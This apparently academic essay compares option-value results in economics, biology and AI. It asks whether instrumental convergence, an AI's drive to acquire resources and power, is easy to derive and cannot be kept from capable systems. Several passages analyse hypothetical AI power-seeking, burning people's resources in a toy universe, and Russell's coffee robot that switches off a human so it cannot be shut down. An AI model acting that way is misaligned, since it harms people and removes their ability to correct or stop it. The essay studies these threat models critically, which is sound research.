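An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one it likes. Which position gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals. In such cases, knowing that power is useful for most goals does not help predict which position an agent will choose.

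Tarsney thinks this matters less if an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power. Whatever an agent wants, no position is better than being able to bring about any outcome at will, and being able to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty is nearly as good. An expected utility maximiser would be inclined to seek such power unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt meant sacrificing too much.

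How tempting an agent finds a bid for absolute power depends on how easily it is satisfied. If the best possible outcome is worth 1 and complete failure 0, an agent that can already count on 0.9 should accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of complete failure in exchange for absolute power, while one that can expect only 0.05 should accept up to 95 per cent. Tarsney adds that the usefulness of power may predict rather little in a world of many powerful agents, where even the strongest cannot hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to get it is dangerous.

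An agent can also have power in his sense without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different toppings and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when agents that seek power would also have reason to take it from others, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

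## Whether the fields found the same result

The closest comparison anyone has made is between quasi-option value, from environmental economics, and the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's book on investment. Fisher wrote both models in the same notation and argued, in the version he published in 2000, that the two values are equivalent. He derived E[max] − max E for both, which is the gap in Jensen's inequality for the maximum. He thought the interpretations agreed too, since a firm gains from postponing only because it will learn something by waiting, and a landowner gains from learning only because she can still change her plans. If he was right, environmental economists could use the much larger body of results on financial options.

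Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found mistakes in the proof. Write N for the value of investing now, L for the value of waiting with learning, and W for the value of waiting without learning. Fisher's expression for the option to postpone was

max(N, L) − max(N, W),

and he simplified it to L − W, which is quasi-option value. That step is correct if waiting is at least as good as investing now both with and without learning. In the widget factory example it isn't. Building now is worth 600, waiting with learning is worth 773, and committing today to build next year is worth 545. The original expression comes to 173, while L − W is 227.

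Mensink and Requate divided Dixit and Pindyck's value into two parts. One is the value of learning, which is exactly quasi-option value. A firm that had committed to build next year would lose 455 if the price fell. Learning lets it avoid this loss half the time, which is worth about 227. The other part is the value of delay by itself. By building a year later, the firm gives up 200 of revenue and saves about 145 of interest, so this part is about minus 55. The two parts add up to 173, allowing for rounding. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through the factory under both definitions and reports that Fisher conceded the point in 2005.

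Delay can also have value when nobody learns anything. Suppose a widget sells for 100 this year and everyone knows it will sell for 200 from next year on. Building now is worth 500 (100 + 2,000 − 1,600), and building next year is worth 545. The option to postpone is worth 45 by Dixit and Pindyck's definition, but the quasi-option value is zero. So Fisher was wrong that postponing has value only because of learning, although learning is the reason in most of the examples economists use.

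Traeger gave the exact relation for all cases. He compares a decision-maker who can wait and learn with one who must invest now or never. His *simple option value* is what the chance to invest later is worth without learning, compared with never investing. In the factory example it is 545. Dixit and Pindyck's value is then

quasi-option value + simple option value − net present value,

where a negative net present value counts as zero, and so does a negative result. For the factory, this is 227 + 545 − 600, or 173 again.

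The two values are sometimes equal. If the factory costs 2,200, its net present value is zero, a commitment to build next year is also worth nothing, and both option values are 500. They remain equal at higher costs. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, trace the disagreement to the cases each side had in mind. Fisher was thinking of land that its owner would leave undeveloped even if she expected no new information, while Mensink and Requate were thinking of a firm that would build at once if it expected none. The values can be equal in the first case, but in the second they differ unless delay by itself costs nothing.

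If the firm received a grant of 200 for building this year, the two values would be far apart. Building now would be worth 800, so the firm should build, and Dixit and Pindyck's value would fall to zero. The quasi-option value would still be 227, because the grant doesn't change what the firm would learn by waiting. The finance paper concludes that quasi-option value has little practical use, since an analyst has to correct it before making a decision. Traeger agrees that Dixit and Pindyck's value is a simpler decision rule, but he thinks quasi-option value is more informative about why someone should wait. Someone who wants to know what a research programme on a forest is worth will probably want the value of learning as a separate number.

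Environmental economists and finance theorists were therefore analysing the same decision, and would recommend the same choice if they analysed it correctly. Both used "option value" to mean the difference between two quantities, but they chose different pairs from the same small set.

### Menus and future tastes

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps asked how a person chooses a menu when she will later pick one item from it. Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant for next month. One serves only fish, another only steak, and a third both. If she knew which dish she would want, the third restaurant would be exactly as good as the better of the other two. If she strictly prefers it to both, she must want to keep her choice open.

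Kreps required two things of her preferences. A menu is at least as good as any part of it, and if adding some items to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a larger menu makes that no better either. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions, choosing among menus drawn from a finite list of items, behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. One can write the value of a menu M as

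E[max U(x, s)],

where the maximum runs over the items x on the menu and the average runs over her possible tastes s. If the diner is equally likely to want fish or steak, and values the dish she wants at 10 and the other at 4, each single-dish restaurant is worth 7 and the one with both is worth 10.

The formula is the left side of Jensen's inequality for the maximum, with tastes in place of states of the world. But Kreps reasoned in the opposite direction from the environmental economists, who began with someone uncertain and worked out what flexibility was worth to her. He began with someone who likes flexibility and showed that she can be described as uncertain. He assumed, rather than proved, that a larger menu is at least as good as a smaller one.

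Her choices of menu also don't reveal how likely she thinks each taste is. A 50 per cent chance of wanting fish, with fish worth 10 and steak worth 4, contributes 5 to the value of any menu with fish and 2 to the value of a menu with only steak. A 10 per cent chance contributes the same amounts if fish is then worth 50 and steak 20. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that this is why the standard versions of Kreps's theorem cannot separate tastes from beliefs. He lets the choice of menu also depend on objective circumstances, to infer a person's beliefs from her choices.

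Turner and colleagues use the same formula in their work on AI, though for a different purpose. Their POWER measure starts from a state's *average optimal value*, which is

E[max f · r].

The vector r lists the reward in each state, and f records how often a plan visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying them gives the total reward the plan would collect. The maximum is over the plans available from the state, and the average is over reward functions. The plans therefore correspond to the menu, and the reward functions to the tastes.

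The results differ, however, in who is uncertain. Kreps's diner doesn't know what she will want, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent knows its reward function, and the average over reward functions represents the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't. This difference can change which choice is best. In Turner and colleagues' example, going north gives more POWER, and an agent that will learn its rewards only after the first step should go north because it expects a better result there. But most reward functions favour going north-east, so an agent that already knows its rewards should usually go that way.

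Turner and colleagues explain the difference by comparing a mean with a median. POWER depends on the average of what the agent can get, so a minority of reward functions under which north is much better can raise it. The share of reward functions that favour an action counts each one equally, regardless of how much better the action is under it. An economist who multiplies the value of flexibility by the number of people who have it would be using the mean, while most claims about what "most agents" will do concern the share.

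POWER also depends on which reward functions one averages over, just as a menu's value depends on the tastes one assigns to the diner. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward function considered is one that rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

### Three claims

People who cite several of these fields in support of one conclusion may be relying on any of three claims:

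1. More options never hurt a lone chooser, as long as the payoff from each option stays the same.
2. Waiting is worth something to a chooser who will learn before the next decision, if some possible news would change what she does.
3. Acquiring resources is worth its cost for most goals.

The table sets out what each field studied and which of these claims it supports.

| Field or work | Who chooses | What is unknown | What they keep or acquire | What it costs | What the work showed |
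|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental economics | A landowner or government | What the land will be worth | Undeveloped land | Income from developing now | Waiting has value if one will learn |
| Real options | A firm | Future prices or costs | The right to invest later | Income lost while waiting, and the risk of rivals | The same, with a rule for when to stop waiting |
| Kreps | A person choosing a menu | Her later tastes | Items on the menu | Nothing | A formula for the value of a menu, assuming that more items never hurt |
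| Food hoarding | Nobody, since selection acts on inherited behaviour | Who will find the food, and how hard the winter will be | Stored food | Energy, predation and theft | Storing spreads if its benefit exceeds its cost |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | An agent that knows what every action will do | Nothing | Resources from a region | Resources used up, and any loss of value in the region | The agent takes resources if they improve its best result by more than they cost |
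| Turner and colleagues | An agent that knows its rewards | The rewards, to an observer | States it can still reach | States it gives up by taking that branch | At least half of the rearranged rewards favour the branch with more options, given certain symmetries |
| Tarsney | An agent that knows its utility function | The utility function, to an observer | A wider range of lotteries | Nothing in the basic case | A random agent tends to choose the wider range |

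Every field somewhere uses the claim that more options never hurt, which is the monotonicity of the maximum. Environmental economists and finance theorists established the claim about waiting. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't support it because they involve no learning, although they use a similar-looking formula. Tarsney's results connect the two subjects because they also cover free information.

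The results on hoarding differ most from the others. A bird's condition for storing an item, (p − q)V > C in the simple model, compares a benefit with a cost and contains no maximum over future choices. Storing can help even when an animal's future is fully predictable. The mice that cache beech seeds, for instance, benefit because eating more in autumn has diminishing returns, whether or not the winter is certain to be hard. By contrast, the benefit in the lemma about waiting comes from being able to respond to news, so waiting has no benefit if the future is certain.

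No field has proved the third claim in general. The hoarding models are closest in subject, but they concern only one goal, leaving descendants, and often imply that an animal should store nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent gains more from acquiring resources than it gives up to get them, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources, and Tarsney claims only some support for the idea. Thorstad reviewed the leading informal and formal defences of instrumental convergence and concluded that none establishes a version strong enough for the argument that power-seeking machines threaten humanity.

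### When extra options do harm

The first claim is limited to a lone chooser because other people may act differently when they know what someone can do. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a buyer willing to pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house when nobody else would pay more than 15,000. Any price in between would suit both sides, and the seller can hold out for a high one. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. A price of 17,000 would then cost him 22,000, so he would refuse it. A seller who knows about the bet does best to accept 16,000. The bet makes some of the buyer's options worse and none better, yet he gets the house for less.

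More time to decide can also hurt everyone involved. Fujii and Ishikawa (2011), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions*, modelled two players who each decide whether to develop now or wait for information. Suppose development earns a total of 4 immediately and later either earns 20 or loses 4, with equal chance. If both develop now, they share everything equally. If one develops now and the other waits, the second enters only if the news is good and then takes 80 per cent of the later gains, while the first bears any loss alone.

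| | The other develops now | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 6 | 4 |
| Wait and learn | 8 | 5 |

The table gives a player's expected payoff. Each player does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and get 5 each. If they had to develop now or never, both would develop and get 6 each. The freedom to delay therefore lowers their combined payoff by 2. A single owner with the same prospects would develop at once and get 12. The freedom to wait wouldn't hurt her, since she could ignore it.

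In this game, the two kinds of option value have opposite signs. Dixit and Pindyck's value, as Fujii and Ishikawa extend it, is the change in the players' combined payoff, which is minus 2. The quasi-option value, by their extended definition, is how much higher the payoff from development would have to be for someone to be willing to go first once the players expect to learn, which is plus 2.6. Fujii and Ishikawa found that both the value of information and the value of being able to delay can be negative in such games, which never happens with one decision-maker in their model.

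Extra options can also harm a person who is alone, if they tempt her. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, considered someone who would choose a smaller menu on purpose. Each item x has a value u(x) according to her long-term judgement and a temptation value v(x). A menu is worth

max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x),

with both maxima taken over the menu. Suppose a salad has a long-term value of 10 and no temptation value, while a burger has a long-term value of 4 and a temptation value of 3. A menu with only the salad is worth 10, and one with only the burger is worth 4. If the menu has both, she still eats the salad, but resisting the burger costs her 3, so the menu is worth 7. With a temptation value of 8, she would eat the burger, and the menu with both would be worth only 4.

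This person does not meet Kreps's first condition, since she prefers part of the menu to the whole menu. The lemma still holds, because adding the burger cannot lower either of the two maxima. But her welfare is the first maximum minus the second, and the burger raises the second by more. The lemma would apply directly to the menu's value only if eating the salad were worth the same to her whether or not the burger was there.

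### Acquiring now or later

Suppose that nobody else responds and that the agent is never tempted. The third claim still doesn't follow from the other two. If S is the set of plans an agent has now, T is the larger set it would have with some resource, and V is the value of the best plan in each, then the monotonicity of the maximum gives

V(T) − V(S) ≥ 0.

The agent should acquire the resource only if this difference is greater than the cost. The lemma allows the difference to be zero, in which case any cost would be too high. The result about waiting doesn't show whether the difference exceeds the cost, because it concerns the value of learning, not the cost of resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes adding options without changing anything else from acquiring something, which can take time, alter the environment or provoke a response. The paper concludes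 only that resources can be useful for some objectives in some environments.

Acquiring one resource also usually means spending another. For example, an agent has 100 in cash and will be given one of two jobs next year, with equal probability. One job needs a computer and the other needs a truck. Each machine costs 100 and has no resale value, and either job pays 150 to an agent with the right machine. If the agent buys the computer now, it expects 75. If it waits until it knows its job, it can be sure of 150. The computer would let the agent do things it cannot do today, but buying the computer would remove the option of buying the truck, so neither position contains all the options of the other.

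For this reason, economists who study real options often recommend against making an irreversible investment now, even when its expected return is good. The firm should wait to build the widget factory even though the factory is a productive resource with a positive net present value. Omohundro, by contrast, expected his chess robot to acquire resources early. If both conclusions came from a single theorem, one of them would have to be wrong.

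They can both be right because they make different assumptions about what an agent loses by waiting. A robot that acquires resources early can use them for longer and keep them from others. Similarly, a firm invests sooner when waiting would lose it income or let rivals get ahead. If the computer in the example would also earn 60 this year, buying it now would be worth 135, and the agent should still wait. If it would earn 80, buying now would be worth 155, and the agent should buy. So an agent cannot decide whether to acquire or wait from the two lemmas alone. It also needs estimates of this year's earnings, the resale value, the chance that someone else will acquire the resource first, and how much it will learn by waiting.

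One could defend the AI argument by saying that money, energy and general-purpose computers keep more options open than a widget factory does, so a machine would acquire those and delay specialised purchases. This seems right and is consistent with real options theory, but it narrows the conclusion, because the agent still has to give up something to get the money or energy, and the general claim about most goals depends on how much it gives up.

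The claim about waiting can give an agent a reason to leave other people's resources alone. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe, the agent finishes with four 1s if it burns all the people's bits and with two if it doesn't. It knows all the consequences in advance, so it gains nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that the people's region, left intact, is equally likely to be worth 3 or nothing to the agent. If the agent will never find out which, leaving the region intact is worth 3.5 on average and burning it is worth 4, so it burns the bits. If it will find out soon and loses nothing by waiting, it should wait, because waiting is worth 4.5 on average. Half the time, though, it would learn that the region is worth nothing to it and then burn the bits.

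## Whether the discoveries were independent

Environmental economists and finance theorists reached the same conclusion about waiting, although they measured its value differently. Unless they reached it separately, their agreement doesn't show that the conclusion is easy to reach. If one group had read it in the other's papers, the two results would count as one discovery.

A *multiple discovery* is a result that two or more people or groups find without learning it from one another. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also included cases in which someone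 unknowingly repeats a discovery from years before. He thought that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are paying attention to the problem. He noted that writers had been rediscovering this hypothesis itself for at least a century and a half.

He had gone further in 1961, claiming in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once need a special explanation. The historian John Hedley Brooke reports one of his arguments, that scientists' concern with being first suggests most single discoveries would have been multiples if someone had not got there first. If Darwin had not published on natural selection, Wallace would have.

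If this stronger claim is right, people would eventually have made nearly every discovery twice, including the difficult ones, so multiple discovery is a poor test of whether an idea was easy to find.

### How often chance repeats a discovery

In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that chance could account for much of the pattern. Imagine many ideas waiting for someone to find them and many attempts, each with a small chance of finding any particular idea. If μ is the average number of times that people find an idea, the probability that they find a given one exactly k times is

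e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which also describes how many raindrops land on each paving stone. Simonton found that values of μ near 1 fitted the historical lists fairly well.

Suppose there are 1,000 ideas and μ is 1. Nobody finds 368 of them, one person finds each of another 368, and two or more people find each of the remaining 264. So 264 of the 632 ideas that anyone finds, or about 42 per cent, are multiples.

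| Average finds per idea (μ) | Ideas that nobody finds | Multiples, as a share of the ideas found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% |
| 4 | 2% | 93% |

Each of the 632 ideas that turned up had a 37 per cent chance of never doing so. A historian who sees only these successes might wrongly conclude from the repetition that the ideas were bound to turn up.

Repetition also doesn't show how hard the problem was for each person who tried it. If a thousand people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an idea, the average number of finds is 1. The average is also 1 if ten people each have a 1 in 10 chance, and the share of discoveries made more than once is almost the same (41 per cent). We can't tell these cases apart without knowing how many people tried. Merton pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and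 failed.

More finders are better evidence. When μ is 1, only 3 per cent of the ideas found have four or more finders, so an idea with that many probably had a higher μ than most. But 3 per cent is still about 19 ideas in the example, and anyone looking for an idea that several fields share will pick one of those 19.

Simonton's model gives every idea the same μ, which recent evidence suggests is wrong. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) analysed more than 40 million journal articles and counted papers as multiples if they independently displaced the same older reference, meaning that later authors cited the new work in place of the old. The distribution of multiples had a long tail, which doesn't fit the Poisson model. Some ideas, possibly including the value of keeping options open, therefore seem to attract far more finders than others. However, two papers can displace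 the same reference without proving the same thing.

Other methods give very different counts. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a search by Michaël Bikard for pairs of papers that other authors often cite together in the same parenthesis. Bikard found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers, but Clancy warns against concluding from this that independent discovery is extremely rare. The method would be especially likely to miss a result that economists and AI researchers had both found, because few authors would know both papers.

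### Who borrowed from whom

The clearest independent discovery in this history dates from 1974, when Arrow and Fisher published their conclusion about irreversible decisions and Henry published the same conclusion in a different journal. Basili and Fontini write that Henry reached it independently of Arrow and Fisher. But all three were contributing to the same debate. Henry called one of his papers *Option values in the economics of irreplaceable assets*, using the term Weisbrod had introduced ten years earlier, and Arrow and Fisher chose their own term with Weisbrod's in mind.

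Traeger says that the environmental work developed independently of the related work in finance until Dixit and Pindyck's book brought real options to a wide audience in 1994. He says this in passing and doesn't trace individual citations, so some finance theorists may have read the papers on land. Still, the finance theorists had a different starting point. Myers got the idea of a real option from the theory of options on shares, which Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton had published in 1973.

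Some economists had written about flexibility much earlier. In 1939 George Stigler considered a firm that has to choose a plant before it knows how much it will sell. One plant might make a widget for 10 at its planned output and for 20 at any other, while a second makes widgets for 12 at any output. The second costs more if sales match the plan, but the firm may do better with it because sales will vary. In the early 1940s Albert Hart argued that a firm should not replace a range of forecasts with their average, because the average leaves out the firm's ability to put off part of its plan until it knows more. Henry made almost the same criticism of cost-benefit analysis thirty years later. In 1964 Tjalling Koopmans asked how people should choose between sets of future options when they don't yet know what they will want, and Kreps's menu theorem addresses that question.

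The 1974 papers may therefore have been partly a rediscovery. Merton thought this happened often, because a published result can go unnoticed until someone finds it again. Or Arrow may have remembered the earlier work, since he had published a survey of theories of choice under risk in 1951. If he did, Hart's and Arrow's work counts as one discovery rather than two.

Biologists openly took their methods from elsewhere. In 1978 Maynard Smith described a growing effort to explain the diversity of life with mathematics from engineering and economics. He did not think the underlying reasoning was new, because Darwin had already explained features of climbing and insect-eating plants by how they helped the plants survive and reproduce. Sigmund (2005) recounts in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* that Maynard Smith also wrote a history of game theory in biology in 1976, making clear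 that he was not the first to use it. Game theory came from a 1944 book on economic behaviour by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Andersson and Krebs used a biological version of it to analyse hoarding and theft.

The AI argument has the same origin. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that self-improving machines converge on a design from von Neumann's work on microeconomics and develop four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk*, posted on his own website (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), starts from the theorem that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility or leave itself open to exploitation. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It will pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, which leaves it with what it started with and less money.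 Omohundro defined exploitation as a loss of resources that brings no benefit by the agent's own standards, so he was treating the loss of resources as a harm before he argued for any drive to acquire them.

Bostrom, Benson-Tilsen and Soares all built on Omohundro, and Turner and colleagues cite the work of all four. These works have different results, but they are not independent discoveries of the idea that machines would seek resources.

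In their section on related research, Turner and colleagues also mention some earlier work outside AI. One example is turnpike theory, in which economists show that the best plan for a long period of growth often stays close to one path of accumulation for most of that time, much as a driver on a long journey spends most of it on the motorway, whatever the destination. They also mention convergent evolution and the way image-recognition networks reliably learn to detect edges. They don't mention option value, so they probably didn't take their formula from Kreps or the environmental economists, although an omission from a list of related work is weak evidence. If they found it independently, they rediscovered a way of measuring the value of a set of options, not the result about waiting to learn.

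### Separate results from shared tools

To judge whether the discoveries were independent, one has to ask whether the discoverers knew of each other's results, and also whether they got their tools from the same place. If two students solve the same problem in different rooms after the same teacher showed them both the method, their success shows only that the problem is easy for someone who knows the method.

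When scientists who had never met made the same discovery, Merton took it as evidence that they were "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". Ogburn had a similar explanation. As Allport summarised it in *Social Change* in 1924, the existing culture supplies the materials and concepts that an inventor needs. On either account, the more often people with the same education make the same discovery, the more we learn about what that education makes easy to discover.

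If we count separate results, the value of waiting to learn may have been discovered about four times: by Hart, by Arrow and Fisher, by Henry, and by the finance theorists. The number falls to three if Arrow knew Hart's work, and to two if the finance theorists had also read the work on wild land. Researchers in biology and AI derived different results, so they do not add to the count.

If discoveries count as independent only when they were made with separate tools, the number of independent discoveries is close to one. Everyone on the list was an economist or had learned finance, and all of them represented a decision as a choice among acts with uncertain payoffs. Suppose a field with this theory of choice has an 80 per cent chance of finding the value of waiting. Five such fields will then all find it about a third of the time. That figure is the same whether a field without the theory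 would have had an 80 per cent chance or none, so the five successes are no evidence of whether such a field would find it.

Ramsey is probably the best exception. He was a mathematician who also wrote on economics, and in 1926 he worked out his own theory of probability and utility, eighteen years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. He then used it to sketch the theorem on the value of evidence that Good published in 1967, so he had to develop the tools as well as find the result. But he was also exceptionally gifted, and his success is therefore weak evidence that the result is easy to find.

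Hoarding animals are another partial exception, since birds and insects evolved the habit separately, but they didn't derive it from a theory of choice. The separate origins show only that, given the winters and food supplies these animals face, storing food often helps them survive.

### The delay between tools and results

If the results were easy, we would expect people to have found them soon after they had the tools. The proof that choosing after learning is at least as good as choosing before uses only averages and comparisons, and mathematicians had worked with expected values since the seventeenth century. The gap between tools and discovery is shorter if we count from the more specialised tools each field used, but it still varies a great deal.

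| Result | Main tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-option value (1974) | Savage's theory of decisions (1954) | 20 years |
| Real options (1976) | Option pricing (1973) | 3 years |
| Hoarding and theft as a game (1978) | Evolutionarily stable strategies (1973) | 5 years |
| Kreps's menu theorem (1979) | Savage's theory of decisions (1954) | 25 years |
| AI drives (2007) | Expected utility theory (1944) | 63 years |
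| POWER (2019) | Markov decision processes (1957) | 62 years |

The short gaps came after a new tool arrived, when many people were looking for uses for it. The longest gaps probably make the idea seem harder to discover than it was, because few people in 1950 had reason to ask what a self-improving machine would do. But a few people did consider such machines early. Good, who understood expected utility very well, wrote in 1965 about machines far more intelligent than people, and he did not argue there that they would try to gather resources.

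Specialists also made mistakes after they had found the right subject, as in the long dispute over the sign of Weisbrod's option value. Fisher's mistaken proof that the two values are equivalent appeared more than twenty-five years after he had helped to define one of them. None of these economists would have had trouble with Jensen's inequality for the maximum. Most of the work was in choosing which quantities to compare and which assumptions were needed, and they made their mistakes in those choices.

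Independent researchers can agree and still be wrong, since, as Merton noted, people sometimes arrive at the same error separately. Researchers have also separately found limits to the argument for waiting. Freeman, and Miller and Lad, each identified the problem of dependent learning, where what people learn depends on what they do. If repeated discovery shows that the argument for waiting is easy to find, it shows that this objection is easy to find too.

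Practice changed slowly as well. In 2013, almost forty years after the papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry, Traeger still described the simple net present value rule as the most common way to evaluate an investment or a change to an ecosystem. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an analyst may know about option value but leave it out because nobody can estimate how much there is to learn. Firms may also allow for option value without using the theory. Dixit and Pindyck noted that companies often demand a return three or four times their cost of capital before they invest, which has much the same effect as setting a high threshold for giving up the option to wait.

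The fields that never found the idea are harder to take into account. This history begins with the fields that did, because they left papers to read. Surgeons, generals, judges and people in many other occupations also have to choose between acting irreversibly and waiting to learn more, but nobody has counted how many professions have faced this question. If five out of six worked out an answer, the idea was probably easy to find, whereas five out of sixty would suggest that it was hard.

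### Whether only the question was slow to arrive

Someone who thinks the results are easy can accept most of this and still reply that noticing the question took a long time, but answering it did not. Arrow and Fisher's paper is eight pages long. Good wrote his to answer the philosopher A. J. Ayer's 1957 question of why anyone should collect new evidence instead of relying on the evidence she already has, and the main proof takes only a few lines. The coincidence of 1974 also fits this reply. By then, economists had been arguing about parks and option value for a decade, so Merton's condition that enough people be paying attention had been met.

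This seems right about the inequality itself, but less convincing about the results that the fields used. If the question was all that was missing, answers should have followed quickly once somebody asked it, but Good's theorem came ten years after Ayer's question and Kreps's fifteen years after Koopmans's. Those gaps could mean that few people were interested or that they found the problem difficult, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. Hart's case doesn't fit the reply very well either. He had both the question and a good part of the answer in the early 1940s, and most economists took no notice.

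Finding the question was also much of the discovery. Weisbrod had asked what a visitor would pay, and Arrow, Fisher and Henry had to ask instead what a decision-maker would learn before her next choice. The short proof applied only after that change, and knowing the proof would not have led anyone to make it.

The reply does not help with the claim that, for most goals, the benefit of acquiring resources outweighs what is given up to get them. Omohundro had raised that question by 2007, and many capable people have worked on it since, but they have proved only special cases.

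## From repeated discovery to the claim that the results cannot be withheld

This history suggests an argument about AI, which one can set out in five premises:

1. Several fields found the same result about keeping options open and acquiring resources.
2. They found it independently.
3. A result that people keep finding is easy to derive.
4. What people can easily derive, a capable mathematical reasoner can easily derive too.
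5. Nobody can remove the result from such a reasoner without also removing mathematics that it needs.

It would follow that developers cannot withhold the result from a system that does serious mathematics, even one trained on nothing else.

This five-step argument is a reconstruction. Published work contains pieces of it, but apparently nobody has put all the steps together. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant recommend leaving knowledge of people out of a system, but they don't ask whether the system would work out the uses of resources by itself. They come closest to this question when they imagine a bug that makes a system built for one limited task pursue some objective without limit. They would prefer that objective to be abstract, such as solving puzzles. But an abstract goal could still be disastrous, as in Minsky's example of the Riemann hypothesis.

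Another proposed design, STEM AI, is a system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect its internal workings to check that it was thinking about nothing else. Proponents accept that the most capable systems of this kind would probably have instrumental goals that conflict with people's interests. They rely on training methods that stop a system from pursuing long-term goals at all, rather than on the system failing to discover that resources are useful. Even then, a system that thinks only about its assigned problems might design a second system that thinks about other things.

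The claim that the results cannot be withheld is more common than the argument for it from repeated discovery. When people on AI forums discuss whether to exclude writing about AI risk from training data, some reply that a system capable of taking over the world could generate those ideas itself. They base this on the system's ability rather than on any history of repeated discovery.

The first two premises are doubtful. The fields share a short piece of mathematics rather than one result, and they mostly took their tools from the same source. The other three premises might still be true of part of what the fields found.

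### Lemma, model and reading

"The result" can mean three things. A *lemma* here is a statement about maxima and averages, with no agent in it. A *model* applies the lemma to an agent that acts over time, by specifying what the agent can do, what each action leads to and what it gets. A *reading* is an interpretation of the model as advice or a prediction about something in the world, such as a forest or a robot.

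A public argument between well-known AI researchers in September 2019 shows how easily people can mix these up. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records Stuart Russell's reply that it is trivial to construct a toy Markov decision process that shows the danger. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human may switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, which Russell called "a simple mathematical observation".

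Zador questioned whether this plan is the best one, since people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun objected that nobody competent would build a very powerful machine without putting safeguards into its objective. Russell answered that he had only described the process as he had defined it, and that one doesn't refute 2 + 2 = 4 by pointing out that the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3.

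Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 2 per cent chance that the human will switch the robot off before it succeeds. The table gives the robot's expected payoff.

| What the modeller assumes | Press the button | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing has no other effect | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pressing brings a 5 per cent chance that others destroy the robot before it gets the coffee | 0.95 | 0.98 |
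| The robot's objective includes a penalty of 10 for harming a person | −9.00 | 0.98 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The button never harms the robot, because the robot can leave it alone. The monotonicity of the maximum guarantees only this absence of harm. Russell's model is the first row. Zador and LeCun disputed whether that row describes a world with people and engineers in it, which no calculation can settle.

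LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a fact about a company. A system that knew only mathematics could construct Russell's model but could not find out about Facebook.

### Whether repeated results are easy

The lemmas have proofs of a few lines, which is enough to show that they are easy without citing their repeated discovery. The premise that repeated results are easy matters only for the models and the readings, where the evidence is more mixed.

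Russell called his model trivial, which seems fair, since it has one robot, one reward and one button, and he had chosen a reward for which the conclusion was obvious. In the same summer, Turner was working on the same idea about instrumental convergence, but he wanted to prove what held for most rewards, so he had to decide what "most" and "power" should mean. He had not finished when the debate took place. In his later *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he recalls that he had to find the right definitions first and could not even imagine what the final theorems would be.

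Turner also thought that the participants in the debate were confused. He thought they should have specified an environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective, then discussed how likely it was that seeking power would be the best policy. None of them did so, although all would have understood the mathematics. Turner was recommending his own approach, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, his account suggests that researchers can find the simplest example of an idea almost at once and take much longer to find a general statement worth proving.

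### The objection from missing prompts

A system that can do research mathematics will easily prove either lemma once someone states it, but it is harder to say whether the system would think of the question. The people in this history each began with something puzzling and looked for mathematics that would explain it. Weisbrod began with a park that might close, Myers with firms that borrowed less than the tax rules seemed to encourage, and Andersson and Krebs with animals that stored food where others could steal it. A system that starts only from the axioms of set theory would have no such observations to explain.

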